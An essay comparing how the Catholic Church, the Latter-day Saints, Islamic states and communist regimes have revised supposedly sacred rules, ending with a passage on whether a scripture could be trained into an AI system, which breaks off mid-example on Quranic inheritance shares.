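Medieval theologians thought that nobody should force a Jew or a pagan to become a Christian, but they treated baptised Christians who rejected the church's teaching differently. From the twelfth century, church judges handed relapsed heretics to the state, which killed them. Thomas Aquinas, the leading medieval theologian, defended this practice against the objection that God is always ready to forgive. He answered that God knows who has truly repented but the church does not, so it presumes that people who relapse were insincere. In the early seventeenth century, the Jesuit Francisco Suárez argued that the church itself could justly punish heretics with death.

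The executions had largely stopped by the nineteenth century, but the principle remained. In 1864 Pius IX issued the Syllabus of Errors, which condemned eighty propositions. Among them were that everyone is free to profess whatever religion he judges true by the light of reason, and that Catholicism no longer needed to be the only religion of the state.

The American Jesuit John Courtney Murray argued in 1948 that Catholic principles did not require governments to repress heresy. His superiors eventually forbade him to write on the subject. Yet the Second Vatican Council, which met from 1962 to 1965, adopted much of his view. The bishops voted 2,308 to 70 to approve *Dignitatis Humanae*, a declaration that people have a right, "founded in the very dignity of the human person", to religious belief free from coercion.

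Noonan attributes the near-unanimity to the bishops' experience. Many of the Europeans had lived under Nazi or Soviet rule, and the Americans came from a country where the church had prospered without state support. Archbishop Marcel Lefebvre, who led part of the opposition and later went into schism, objected that if the new teaching was true, the church's old teaching must have been false.

### The death penalty

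Early Christians mostly accepted executions as an ordinary part of Roman law. The Roman Catechism of 1566, which the church issued to guide parish priests, also accepted them as a lawful form of killing. John Paul II narrowed this position in 1995, allowing executions only if society had no other way to defend itself. He thought such cases were very rare, if they existed at all.

In 2018 Francis removed the remaining exception. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *New revision of number 2267 of the Catechism of the Catholic Church* (2018), which he approved, acknowledges that the death penalty was "long considered an appropriate response" to certain crimes but calls it "inadmissible because it is an attack on the inviolability and dignity of the person". In April 2026, Leo XIV repeated those words in *Video Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*, addressed to campaigners marking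 fifteen years since Illinois abolished the death penalty.

The *Letter to the Bishops regarding the new revision of number 2267* (2018), from the Vatican's Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, defends the change as an "authentic development" that does not contradict earlier teaching. Part of the argument is that modern prisons can protect the public, so the state no longer needs to kill dangerous people. Earlier popes may therefore have been right to allow executions when prisons were worse.

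But the letter also appeals to a dignity that criminals keep whatever they have done and whatever the quality of prisons. If executing a murderer attacks his dignity today, it presumably did so in 1566. Calling executions "inadmissible" forbids them now but leaves open whether they were always wrong.

### Reversal or development

In *A Church That Can and Cannot Change* (2005), Noonan argues that the Catholic Church must keep the faith it received from the apostles but has changed its moral doctrine. It once accepted slavery, which it now calls intrinsically evil, and condemned interest, which it now allows. He thinks experience drove the changes, and much of it came from outsiders. Quakers were the first critics of slavery, and an anticlerical Italian, Cesare Beccaria, was the first effective critic of the death penalty. Governments abolished slavery within about a century, and Catholic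 moralists followed them.

Noonan's critics rely on a theory of how doctrine develops that John Henry Newman, an English theologian, published in 1845, the year he converted to Catholicism. He thought that later Christians could draw out ideas that earlier Christians had held without fully stating them, and that a true development keeps the principles of the original idea. The Catholic treatise *Christian Moral Principles* says that contradicting the church's earlier teaching does not count as developing it.

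Newman's view of slavery is awkward for his followers. In 1863 a friend asked him to comment on a lecture that called slavery intrinsically evil. Newman wanted slavery to end but would not call it intrinsically evil, because then St Paul would have had to order Philemon, a Christian slaveholder, to free all his slaves at once. If John Paul II's 1993 statement drew out something already present in Christian teaching, Newman, the church's leading theorist of development, did not find it there.

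In First Things' *Development or Reversal?*, Cardinal Avery Dulles argues in detail against Noonan. He distinguishes revealed truths, which are permanent, from social teaching, which applies permanent principles to changing societies. He argues that the biblical ban on interest protected poor people from exploitation. In his account, when lenders began to finance trade and industry, moralists learned to allow fair compensation for risk and lost profits, while still condemning extortionate rates.

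Dulles points to popes who ordered colonists to free enslaved people in the Canary Islands, the Philippines and South America, but he denies that any pope or council made a sweeping condemnation of slavery as such. John Paul II listed slavery as an intrinsic evil alongside deportation and degrading working conditions, and Dulles thinks the pope would have accepted exceptions if pressed.

Dulles is most convincing on interest, since a loan to a hungry farmer and an investment in a merchant's voyage are different transactions. He is much less convincing on religious liberty, where he argues that nineteenth-century popes were resisting governments that seized church schools and suppressed religious orders, and that the principle of not coercing consciences never changed. But Suárez defended killing heretics long before those governments existed.

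Benedict XVI took a similar position to Dulles but conceded a little more. According to the book review *A Church That Can and Cannot Change by John T. Noonan Jr* (2006), he told Vatican officials in 2005 that the council had corrected some historical decisions, but that this only looked like a break with the past because the underlying principles had survived.

*A Response to John T. Noonan, Jr* (1999), by a former law clerk of Noonan's, shows that the two sides often measure different things. Religious liberty is the largest change in conduct, because the church once required rulers to persecute heretics and now forbids it. The death penalty involves the largest change in reasoning. Theologians used to think that executing a guilty person did good by restoring justice, whereas John Paul II regarded it as a harm that only necessity could excuse. Lending at interest is the hardest change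 to reconcile with earlier official teaching, because popes, three councils and the theologians had all condemned it.

The dispute affects what a future pope can do. If Noonan is right, a pope who becomes convinced that a moral teaching is mistaken can drop it, unless the church has made it infallible. If Dulles is right, the pope must also show that the old principle survives and that circumstances have changed. This requirement limits him, but the four cases suggest that theologians can usually meet it when the church's leaders want them to.

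Admitting an error also makes it harder for a church's later leaders to return to the old teaching. Dulles thinks that radical slavery is never permissible but that "more or less moderate forms of subjection and servitude" will always exist. A later pope who shared this view could tolerate some kinds of bondage again without contradicting his predecessors. Faisal's abolition of slavery in Saudi Arabia had the same weakness, since he never said that slavery was wrong in itself.

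### Infallibility as a ratchet

Catholics believe that God protects the church from error when it teaches in certain ways. The First Vatican Council declared in July 1870 that the pope is infallible when he uses his full authority to define a doctrine of faith or morals for the whole church. The world's bishops can also teach infallibly without meeting, if they and the pope agree that all Catholics must hold a doctrine definitively. The church calls this the ordinary and universal magisterium.

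Under the doctrine of infallibility, church leaders can settle an open question, but their successors cannot reopen it. If a pope admitted that an infallible teaching was false, he would also be admitting that God had not protected the church from error.

The ban on women priests is an example of the ratchet. Some theologians had treated it as a matter of church discipline, which a pope could change. In *Ordinatio Sacerdotalis*, John Paul II (1994) declared that the church has "no authority whatsoever" to ordain women as priests and that all Catholics must hold this judgment definitively. This meant that no pope had the power to lift the ban, so a successor could not do so simply by choosing differently.

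The 1994 letter did not itself use the pope's power to define a doctrine infallibly. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Responsum ad Propositum Dubium Concerning the Teaching Contained in "Ordinatio Sacerdotalis"* (1995) attributes the teaching's infallibility to the ordinary and universal magisterium. On this account, the bishops had settled the question long before the letter was issued.

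The Catholic Church has not yet settled whether women can be ordained as deacons, who rank below priests and can baptise and preach but cannot say Mass. In July 2022 a papal commission voted seven to one that the evidence ruled out moving towards ordaining women as deacons. But the *Summary of the Study Commission Report on the Female Diaconate* (2026) records that the same motion called this assessment strong but not definitive, unlike the judgment on priests. USCCB's *Papal commission votes against ordaining women deacons* reports that in another vote, two of ten members supported ordaining women deacons, six opposed it and two abstained. A pope could still allow women deacons without denying any infallible teaching.

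The ratchet depends on agreement about which teachings are infallible, so Catholics can avoid it by disputing that a teaching was infallible. Under canon law, no doctrine counts as infallibly defined unless this is clearly established. Theologians have already argued this way about charging interest. According to the *Response to John T. Noonan, Jr*, the Catholic Encyclopedia of 1913 argued that Benedict XIV's letter of 1745 could not be infallible because he had addressed it only to Italian bishops. A decree of 1836 extended the letter to the whole church, but the encyclopedia's contributor denied that this could make it infallible afterwards.

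A future pope could similarly argue that the world's bishops never met the conditions for an infallible judgment on women priests, and that the 1995 reply, which was not itself infallible, was mistaken. His task would be harder than that of the theologians who relaxed the ban on interest, because the Vatican has explicitly stated in two modern documents that the matter is closed. Infallibility therefore makes revision much harder, but later leaders can still decide that a predecessor misapplied it.

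### A living prophet

Latter-day Saints have a more direct way to change a doctrine. Joseph Smith founded their church in 1830 and taught that God still speaks through living prophets. Members regard the church's president as a prophet and accept some presidents' revelations as scripture, alongside the Bible and the Book of Mormon. Because members believe God can replace an earlier command with a new one, a president does not have to show that the new command was implicit in the old.

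The Latter-day Saint church also once governed territory. Its members began settling around the Great Salt Lake in 1847, and Brigham Young, Smith's successor, was both church president and governor of Utah Territory for most of the 1850s.

### The end of plural marriage, 1890

Smith recorded a revelation in 1843 that allowed a man to marry several wives and threatened damnation for those who rejected the new marriage covenant. The church announced the practice publicly in 1852.

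The United States government spent nearly thirty years trying to stop Latter-day Saint polygamy. Congress banned bigamy in the territories in 1862, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1879 that religious freedom did not protect the practice. An 1882 law took the vote from polygamists and made it easier to imprison them. An 1887 law dissolved the church as a legal corporation and let the government seize most of its property.

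The church's leaders at first refused to give way. In September 1886 John Taylor, then president and in hiding from federal officers, wrote down a revelation in which God says of his law, "I have not revoked this law, nor will I". But in May 1890 the Supreme Court upheld the seizure of church property. That September Taylor's successor, Wilford Woodruff, issued a statement known as the Manifesto, in which he said he would obey the law and advised members not to enter any marriage "forbidden by the law of the land". A church conference accepted it on 6 October.

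Woodruff later told members God had shown him that if they continued plural marriage, the government would take their temples and imprison their leaders. He made the outside pressure part of his religious explanation. A Catholic theologian defending continuity might have been embarrassed to cite such pressure, but a prophet can say that God took the circumstances into account.

Some church leaders continued to secretly approve new plural marriages until 1904, when President Joseph F. Smith threatened to excommunicate anyone who performed or entered one. The church has since enforced the ban strictly, but the 1843 revelation remains in its scriptures. Breakaway groups that still practise polygamy argue that Woodruff gave in to the government and that God never withdrew the command.

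### The end of the racial bar, 1978

In 1852 Young announced that men of Black African descent could not hold the priesthood, which the church otherwise gave to nearly all its male members. The rule also kept Black men and women out of the most important temple ceremonies. Under Joseph Smith, the church had ordained at least a few Black men, and no published revelation established the ban. The church's highest leaders nonetheless called the ban a "direct commandment from the Lord" in 1949.

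Civil rights groups criticised the rule in the 1960s, and some universities refused to play sports against the church's Brigham Young University. In 1969 Hugh Brown, one of the president's counsellors, tried to end the rule by administrative decision. Harold Lee, a senior apostle who believed only a revelation could end it, blocked him. The belief that God had imposed the rule delayed its removal by almost a decade.

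By 1978 the protests had faded, but the church was growing in Brazil, where many members had mixed ancestry and local leaders struggled to tell who was eligible for ordination. A temple was about to open in São Paulo, and some members who had helped pay for it could not fully use it. On 1 June, President Spencer Kimball prayed about the matter with his counsellors and apostles, and they reported a shared revelation. On 9 June the church announced that it would ordain worthy men "without regard for race or color".

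The bar had lasted 126 years, and most members accepted its end immediately. Bruce McConkie, an apostle who had defended the bar in print, told church teachers that August to forget what he and earlier leaders had said, because they had spoken "with a limited understanding". In 2013 the church rejected its former leaders' theories about why God had excluded Black people, but it did not say outright that the exclusion had been a mistake.

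The federal government nearly destroyed the church before Woodruff acted, whereas Kimball faced much weaker outside pressure and a practical problem that came from the church's own success. In both cases the church's president could change the rule within months of deciding to, but he had to want the change and persuade the other senior leaders to agree.

A prophet can also tighten rules. In November 2015 the Latter-day Saint church barred most children of same-sex couples from baptism, and its most senior apostle, Russell Nelson, soon described this as the revealed will of God. In April 2019, when Nelson was president, the church dropped the policy and attributed that decision to revelation too.

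## Whether values tied to scripture are harder to revise

The Latter-day Saint church dropped its policy on the children of same-sex couples after less than four years, while Catholic officials took centuries to stop challenging people who lent at interest. Leaders had attributed both rules to God, so a claim of divine origin can't by itself explain how long a rule lasts. It also matters who interprets the text, how much the rule burdens them and who is pressing them to change it.

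### The cases side by side

The times in this table run from the first clear pressure for change, or from the nearest event with a firm date.

| Regime or church | Who interprets | What changed | Route | Time taken | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | Prime minister and his lawyers | Ban on polygamy, 1956 | Reinterpretation | Months from independence | A new government's programme |
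| Iran | Supreme leader and his appointees | Labour law, 1990 | Expediency override | 3 years from the labour minister's question | Deadlock over the bill |
| Iran | As above | Lower clerical rank for the leader, 1989 | Ruler's command, then amendment | 4 months from the heir's removal | No loyal successor of high rank |
| Iran | As above | Fewer hijab patrols, 2022–26 | Non-enforcement | Under 4 years from Mahsa Amini's death | Protest and war |
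| Afghanistan | Emir | Nothing: girls' secondary schools stay shut | None | 5 years so far | Foreign and clerical criticism |
| Saudi Arabia | King, through scholars he appoints | Abolition of slavery, 1962 | Ruler's command | About 26 years from limits on slave imports | Egypt, Yemen, the United Nations |
| Saudi Arabia | As above | Women driving, 2018 | Ruler's command | 9 months from the decree, after decades of hostile fatwas | Need for workers and investors |
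| Catholic Church | Pope and bishops | Tolerance of interest, 1830 | Reinterpretation, then non-enforcement | 405 years from traders' complaints | Commerce |
| Catholic Church | As above | Right to religious liberty, 1965 | Reinterpretation | 101 years from the Syllabus of Errors | Experience of Nazi and Soviet rule |
| Latter-day Saints | Church president | End of plural marriage, 1890 | New revelation | 28 years from the first federal ban | Confiscation and prison |
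| Latter-day Saints | As above | End of the racial bar, 1978 | New revelation | Under 20 years from civil rights protests | Growth in Brazil |

The figures depend heavily on the starting point. Counting from the church council of 1139 gives 691 years for interest instead of 405. The rough order of the changes is more reliable. They happened fastest where one man could settle the matter, and slowest where theologians had to show that the new teaching agreed with the old. But a single interpreter speeds up change only if he wants it. Hibatullah could reopen Afghanistan's secondary schools to girls at any time, yet he has kept them out for five years.

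Whether a change bans or permits something also seems to matter. The bans on polygamy and slavery did not require anyone to disobey a verse, whereas tolerating interest meant permitting something that scripture appears to forbid, and that change took the longest.

### What rulers give up first

Rules that worked against the rulers' interests mostly gave way sooner than rules that kept them in power. Saudi Arabia's monarchy let women drive when it needed their labour, but it jailed the women who had campaigned for the change. Faisal freed the slaves in 1962, but the basic law he promised at the same time took thirty years. Iran's leaders have overridden traditional contract law, yet they put the jurist's leadership beyond amendment, though they changed a rule about the leadership within months when it got in their way.

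Afghanistan is a partial exception. The ban on girls' education is depriving the country of doctors, teachers and foreign recognition, but it does little harm to Hibatullah himself. The pattern therefore depends on how much a rule harms the people who can change it, and a government can long keep a rule that mostly harms others. The Latter-day Saint racial bar fits the pattern less well, because the church's leaders faced only mild pressure by 1978 and gained no obvious power from lifting it.

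The argument also risks being circular, because an observer could decide after the event that any abandoned rule was a burden on the rulers and any surviving rule was useful to them. The Saudi and Latter-day Saint cases avoid this problem best, since Saudi officials worried about investors, and Woodruff about his temples, before the rules changed. Iran's compulsory hijab is harder to classify. The country's leaders have a reason to defend it because it symbolises clerical rule, but enforcing it set off protests that threatened them.

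### Offering money for a sacred value

Even if rulers can easily revise a value, the public might refuse the change. Psychologists who study such refusals call the values behind them "sacred", meaning that people will not trade them for money or other ordinary goods. Earlier laboratory studies, mostly with North American students and invented scenarios, found that people gave up supposedly sacred commitments fairly easily. Some researchers concluded that the values were only "pseudosacred".

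In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues tested the idea on people with more at stake. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises on offer. The researchers classed as "moral absolutists" those who rejected any trade over the issue, however much it would benefit their people. These were the 46 percent of settlers who would never give up part of the Land of Israel, 54 percent of the students, and roughly 80 percent of the refugees.

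Each participant responded to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, assigned at random. The first version contained only the painful compromise. The second added a material benefit, and the third added a symbolic concession by the other side. The researchers ran two such experiments in each group:

- **Settlers.** In one experiment Israel would leave 99 percent of the West Bank. The added benefit was $1 billion a year from the United States for a hundred years, and the symbolic concession was that Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return. In the other, Israel would recognise that right as historically legitimate without admitting any refugees. The benefit was a life free of war and terrorism, and the concession was Palestinian recognition of the Jewish people's right to the land.
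- **Refugees.** In one experiment they would give up the right of return. The benefit was $1 billion a year for a hundred years from the United States and the European Union, and the concession was that Israel would give up its own sacred claim to the West Bank. In the other, Palestinians would recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees could settle only in a Palestinian state. They were offered either freedom from Israeli violence or symbolic recognition of the right of return.
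- **Students.** In one experiment Palestinians would recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel, in return for $1 billion a year for ten years or an Israeli apology and recognition of their right to a state. In the other, they would give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem, in return for $1,000 a year per family or an Israeli renunciation of its sacred right to the West Bank.

Adding a benefit to the deal reduced anger and support for violent opposition among participants who were not absolutists, but increased both among the absolutists. The absolutists reacted this way even when the benefit was peace rather than money, and even when the money came from Israel's main ally, so the settlers were not simply rejecting an enemy's bribe.

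Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They cut by about half both the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust and the odds that a refugee would report joy at news of a suicide attack. Intense support for violence among settlers fell by roughly three quarters. The concessions did not make people more confident that the deal would be carried out, so practical optimism probably doesn't explain the results. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, similarly told the researchers in 2006 that if Israel apologised for 1948, "then we can talk" about the right of return.

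The deals in the study were hypothetical, so respondents could answer angrily without consequence. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look only for an effect in the predicted direction and make a positive result easier to obtain. They could randomly assign the deals but not the sacred values, so absolutists may have differed from their neighbours in other ways, such as militancy.

Later studies, largely by the same group of researchers, extend the finding. In an extract carried by The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), Scott Atran reports that offers backfired in work that also covered Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. They backfired over religious matters such as sharia and Jerusalem, but also over Iran's right to nuclear capability, which had no religious content at first. This counts against the idea that scripture is what makes a value sacred. *What Sustains Wars*,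 a later review of research on committed fighters, warns that buying them off could backfire, but accepts that calculation also plays a part in conflicts.

A population as a whole can be more flexible than its absolutists. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* compared 256 possible deals using representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians, and found 55 that both publics preferred to the status quo. The most popular combined practical benefits, such as freedom of movement and prisoner releases, with recognition of Israel as the Jewish people's nation state. Such recognition had enraged the absolutists among the students in 2007. The two results are compatible because a deal can be popular on average even if a committed minority would fight it.

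For religious states, these experiments suggest that how leaders present a change may matter as much as its content. Foreign governments that offer the Taliban aid in return for girls' schools could make some supporters of the ban more determined. Woodruff instead set one sacred value against another, telling his followers they would lose their temples if they kept plural marriage. Ginges and colleagues note that people can make trades of that kind. Reinterpretation avoids a trade, since believers who accept that women's driving was always permissible give nothing up.

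But the experiments measured how ordinary people reacted to outsiders' proposals, while in most of the table's cases a few leaders decided. Atran and Axelrod, however, interviewed leaders on both sides of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict for *Reframing Sacred Values* to compare them with their publics. Leaders who talk about a sacred value in an interview may still bargain over it in private, as the Saudi scholars' unpublished fatwa on driving suggests.

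### Inheritance law and the missing corporation

The best historical evidence that scripture can make a society rigid comes from business law. Around the year 1000 the Middle East was richer than western Europe, and merchants in both places used much the same partnership contracts. By the nineteenth century Europe had banks, stock markets and large permanent companies, and the Middle East had none that its Muslims had developed. The economist Timur Kuran traces much of this gap to a few verses on inheritance. Kuran (2004), in *Why the Middle East Is Economically Underdeveloped*, argues as follows:

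1. The Quran reserves two thirds of an estate for a long list of relatives in fixed shares. The owner can leave only the remaining third by will.
2. Under Islamic law a partnership ended when any partner died, and his heirs could claim his share at once. A rich merchant with several wives might leave a dozen heirs.
3. Each additional partner therefore made an early break-up more likely, so merchants kept partnerships small, rarely above six people, and usually formed them for a single trading mission.
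4. Small, brief partnerships had no need of standardised accounts, layers of management or tradable shares, so nobody developed them.
5. The Bible sets out no system of inheritance. Parts of Europe could adopt primogeniture, which leaves most wealth to the eldest son, and a surviving partner then had only one heir to deal with. Larger firms became safer, and they created the problems that the joint-stock company and the corporation later solved.

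Islamic law recognised only human beings as legal persons, so it did not recognise corporations, which can own property, sue and outlive their founders. It did allow the *waqf*, a long-lived trust that an owner endowed to provide a service such as a school or a fountain. The Quran doesn't mention the waqf. Officials developed it in the eighth century, largely to protect their property from confiscation, and a founder could use it to favour one child over the heirs specified in the Quran. But the founder's instructions bound the trust permanently, so later managers could not lawfully merge trusts or change their purpose. Managers who quietly got around these rules had an interest in keeping the system as it was.

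The corporation came late to the Ottoman Empire, and from abroad. *The Absence of the Corporation in Islamic Law* (Kuran, 2005) describes how in 1851 Sultan Abdülmecit sponsored the empire's first mainly Muslim-owned joint-stock company, an Istanbul shipping firm with 2,000 tradable shares. That firm was not a corporation, but 43 of the 46 companies founded over the next half century were, and these were set up mainly by foreigners or by local minorities under foreign protection. The Ottoman parliament passed a law of corporations in 1908, and by 1920 another 56 corporations with traded shares had been founded, half of them by Muslims alone.

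Unlike Muslims, Christians and Jews in the empire could choose which law governed their contracts. For centuries, Muslims and these minorities did business under Islamic law and prospered about equally. Once western law offered better ways to organise a firm, the minorities switched to it and pulled ahead. This suggests that Islamic law held Muslims back, since a general cause such as poor geography or bad government should have affected everyone. But foreign protection also gave the minorities other advantages, so the difference in law may not explain the whole gap.

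Kuran argues that fixed scriptural rules on inheritance kept contract law from changing, even though scripture contains little about contracts. If he is right, a rule can do great damage that nobody intends and nobody notices for centuries. He does not accuse Islam of hostility to trade, and he points out that Islamic taxation was highly adaptable.

Critics object to how much this account attributes to scripture. MERIP's *Timur Kuran, The Long Divergence* (2011), a review of his later book, says readers who suspect the book of crude generalisation about Islam would be "mostly correct", though it also finds something important in the book. Malik's *Was the Middle East's economic descent a legal or political failure?* argues in more detail that Ottoman politics decided where Islamic law applied. The state owned nearly all cultivable land, and the sultan's own law governed who inherited the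 right to use it, so the Quranic shares did not apply to the empire's main form of wealth. If sultans had wanted large private companies, they could have moved commerce under their own law as well.

Malik also shows that the waqf was less rigid in practice than its rules. From the sixteenth century, more than half of new Ottoman trusts held cash, which they lent for a fixed charge that closely resembled interest. The practice spread despite fierce argument among scholars. The Ottoman state repeatedly reorganised its taxes, sold bonds and adopted the latest weapons, but it banned printing. Malik concludes that rulers accepted change when it helped the regime survive. The pattern in Iran and Saudi Arabia is similar.

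His evidence weakens Kuran's argument but does not refute it. Sultans may have had the power to exempt merchants from the inheritance verses, but they would have had to override one of the most explicit passages of law in the Quran for people who mattered little to them. The text made reform harder, and the rulers had little reason to attempt it. Saudi Arabia has still not changed the Quranic inheritance shares.

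The history of interest supports this mixed explanation. Rubin (2011), in *Institutions, the Rise of Commerce and the Persistence of Laws*, notes that Islam and Christianity both restricted interest for centuries, but only Christianity eventually dropped its bans. Rubin attributes the difference partly to early Muslim rulers' greater dependence on religious authorities for legitimacy. In Europe, growing trade loosened the restrictions and made the church less useful to kings, which loosened them further. According to Calder (2016), in *God's Technicians*, the Islamic prohibition still supports a $2 trillion finance industry, although Judaism and Christianity once treated interest as gravely sinful too.

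### Constitutions that put Islam above other law

Some constitutions try to protect religious law from later politicians. In *Constitutional Islamization and Human Rights*, Ahmed and Ginsburg (2014) studied every national constitution since 1789 and found what they call Islamic supremacy clauses in 38 constitutions from 19 countries. These clauses either void any law contrary to Islam, in which case they are called repugnancy clauses, or make Islam a main source of legislation.

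Iran adopted the first repugnancy clause in 1907, declaring that "to all ages" no law may contradict Islam. The idea probably came from British India. Colonial courts there let subjects keep their customary law unless a judge found it repugnant to "natural justice, equity and good conscience", and the Iranian drafters seem to have replaced British morality with Islam as the standard. Muslim-majority countries that were once British colonies are still more likely than others to have repugnancy clauses. Democracies and dictatorships adopt supremacy clauses at about the same rate.

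New supremacy clauses usually came with new rights. In countries that already had a constitution, the one that introduced a clause contained on average 20.5 more rights than its predecessor, out of 117 that Ahmed and Ginsburg tracked. They explain this as a bargain in which religious parties and liberals, who do not trust each other, each demand and get constitutional protection against the other's future laws. In Afghanistan, King Nadir Shah added a clause in 1931 to reassure conservatives, after a constitution without one had helped provoke the revolt that toppled his predecessor. Ahmed and Ginsburg accept that these rights may mean little in practice.

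Countries rarely remove Islamic supremacy clauses. Ahmed and Ginsburg name only two that dropped them from a later constitution, Afghanistan after the Soviet invasion and the Comoros, though their list shows other gaps. Syria had no clause during its union with Egypt from 1958, Somalia's 1979 constitution had none, and Sudan gave up its repugnancy clause in 2005 while keeping Islam as a source of law. But the clause returned in Syria in 1964, in Afghanistan in 1987 and in Somalia in 2004. Even Egypt's military government kept its clause in 2014, while it was violently suppressing Islamists. Ahmed and Abbasi (2023), in *Constitutional Islamization and Islamic Supremacy Clauses*, still count such clauses in the constitutions of almost half of all Muslim countries.

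This durability is weaker evidence of rigid values than it appears. Constitutional provisions of all kinds tend to survive into the next constitution, and a clause can survive while officials ignore it. Iran's 1907 article also created a council of clerics to review legislation, but governments disregarded the council for most of the next seventy years. In Kuwait, litigants have cited Islam's constitutional status to keep women out of public posts. Yet its constitutional court refused to make women in parliament cover their hair, because sharia had no single position on headscarves.

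### Secular doctrines: China and North Korea

Secular regimes have treated their doctrines as infallible. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* quotes a Nazi declaration that "the Führer is always right" and a Khmer Rouge slogan that the party could not make mistakes. If such doctrines resist change as strongly as religious ones, concentrated power may make values almost as hard to revise without scripture as with it.

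When Mao Zedong died in 1976, his successor Hua Guofeng promised to uphold all of Mao's decisions and follow all of his instructions. Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had twice removed from power, answered with a phrase Mao had used, "seek truth from facts". Within a few years the party was breaking up the collective farms and inviting foreign investors. In 1981 it formally judged that Mao had made grave errors, above all in the Cultural Revolution, but that his achievements outweighed them. It also defined Mao Zedong Thought as the party's collective wisdom, which meant that Mao himself could have departed from it.

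The Chinese Communist Party revised its doctrine by a method familiar in Catholic theology. It kept the founder's authority, and its leaders decided what his principles had really meant. The party gave up the part of its doctrine that was keeping China poor, but it kept the doctrine of party rule, which kept its leaders in office. Deng made party rule one of four principles that nobody could question.

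North Korea's leaders made no comparable change. Since 1974 a set of ten principles has required unconditional obedience to the founder, Kim Il Sung, and his son and grandson have ruled as his heirs. After the famine of the 1990s the state tolerated private markets but never renounced the planned economy, much as Iran has tolerated unveiled women without renouncing compulsory veiling. In early 2024 Kim Jong Un did abandon his grandfather's goal of peaceful reunification with the South, so the ruler can revise even this doctrine when he wants to.

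The most plausible reason for the difference is succession. Deng could blame Mao without damaging his own claim to lead, but a Kim who admitted that the founder had been badly wrong would undermine the family's right to rule. Comparing two countries can't prove this, and these two also differed in size and in their relations with the United States. But neither had a sacred text in the religious sense, and they ended up differing about as much as Saudi Arabia and Afghanistan.

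### What a sacred text adds

Concentrated power explains most of the timing of change in these cases, but sacred texts also seem to make some changes harder and less final. The harder changes are mainly those that would permit what an explicit verse forbids or alter what it prescribes. Changes are less final because the old texts can still be cited. Al-Fawzan can still call slavery part of Islam because the verses that regulate it remain in scripture, and polygamist sects can still cite the revelation of 1843. No Muslim or Christian government could let its scripture go out of print, as a secular party can with its founder's writings.

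The permanence of scripture also helps people who oppose their rulers. The Taliban cannot stop scholars in Cairo or Karachi from reading the Quran and concluding that girls should go to school, and the clerics of Najaf can tell Iran's leader that he is not yet a jurist. By contrast, no respected body of scholars outside North Korea studies Kim Il Sung's works and could tell his grandson that he has misread them. A shared scripture can therefore limit a ruler's freedom to invent doctrine, as long as independent readers survive and can make themselves heard.

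### Revision under pressure

All this evidence has a selection problem, because almost every revision in the table happened under pressure, often from foreign governments or investors. A regime that dominated the world might not face such pressure. The record shows that religious authorities can revise their rules under pressure, but it contains few tests of whether they would do so without it.

The table also leaves out regimes that fell before they revised their rules, which makes religious government look more flexible than it has been. The first Taliban emirate was still keeping girls out of school when it was conquered in 2001. A world government could not end that way, because there would be no outside army to conquer it.

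Foreign rivals threatened these governments and also showed them that their rules were holding back their economies. Kuran stresses that Islamic inheritance law never made the Middle East poorer in absolute terms. Abdülmecit backed his shipping company because he could see foreigners and minorities running larger firms than Muslims did. Without a foreign economy for comparison, an Ottoman sultan might not have known that his own lacked anything.

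Even a theocracy that ruled the whole world would face some pressure to revise its values. The Latter-day Saint bar on Black priests became unworkable because the church had converted so many Brazilians, and Iran lowered the religious rank required of its leader because the obvious heir had turned against the regime. A dominant theocracy would still have successions, shortages and believers who did not fit its categories, unless AI let it manage these too.

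## Whether a sacred text can be written into an AI system

A government that wanted an AI system to enforce its values would have to specify them. Religious governments seem to have an advantage because their scripture is already in writing and nobody may edit it, whereas people who want an AI to be fair or kind have no agreed text to give it. The best AI systems can also recall the Quran almost perfectly. But the Quran does not contain a complete legal system. Muslim jurists had to supplement it with other rules, and they disagree about which ones.

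### Training on a written charter

Some companies already train AI on a written statement of values. Anthropic, an American company, published one in 2023 for its language model, Claude. It drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, among other sources, according to *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following*. The document that replaced it in January 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), runs to more than 35,000 tokens, or word fragments. Anthropic's post *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains how the company uses it in training:

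1. Claude produces training material from the document. This includes texts that help a model learn it, conversations in which it might matter, and replies that fit it.
2. Claude also ranks possible replies.
3. Anthropic can train later versions of Claude on all this material, which makes them more likely to answer as the document asks.

Training stores the rules in the model itself, so the finished model does not look them up each time. Willison (2026), in a blog note also called *Claude's new constitution*, describes how a user got one version of Claude to reproduce a long account of its values that it had learned in training and that was not in its standing instructions.

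Every step involves interpretation. People decide what the charter contains. When Claude writes sample replies, it applies the charter's general words to particular situations, and its earlier training affects how. Ranking the replies requires further judgment. A government that replaced Anthropic's charter with the Quran would therefore get a model trained on an AI's reading of the Quran. Its clerics would have to check a very large number of those readings or take them on trust.

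Anthropic rewrote its charter partly because Claude had trouble applying the old guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). The new version relies more on explaining the reasons for rules, so that the model can extend them to unforeseen cases. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons (Azar, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, 2026).

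A state can't add explanations to scripture, but it can supply commentary alongside it. Muslim jurists have written commentaries for more than a thousand years, and engineers could train a model on many thousands of cases that jurists have decided. In this respect, religious law is easier to encode than a bare instruction to be fair. But the advantage comes from the jurists' work rather than the text's sacredness, and secular law has it too. A tax code with a century of court rulings behind it is probably easier to encode than the Quran.

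### A husband and two sisters

Inheritance is the most arithmetical part of Islamic law. The Quran assigns fixed fractions of an estate to particular relatives, so if engineers could program any part of the law without a person to interpret it, they should be able to program this one.

Suppose a woman dies leaving a husband and two full sisters, but no children or parents. Verse 4:12 entitles the husband of a childless woman to half her estate. Verse 4:176 entitles two sisters to two thirds. Together they are owed more than she left:

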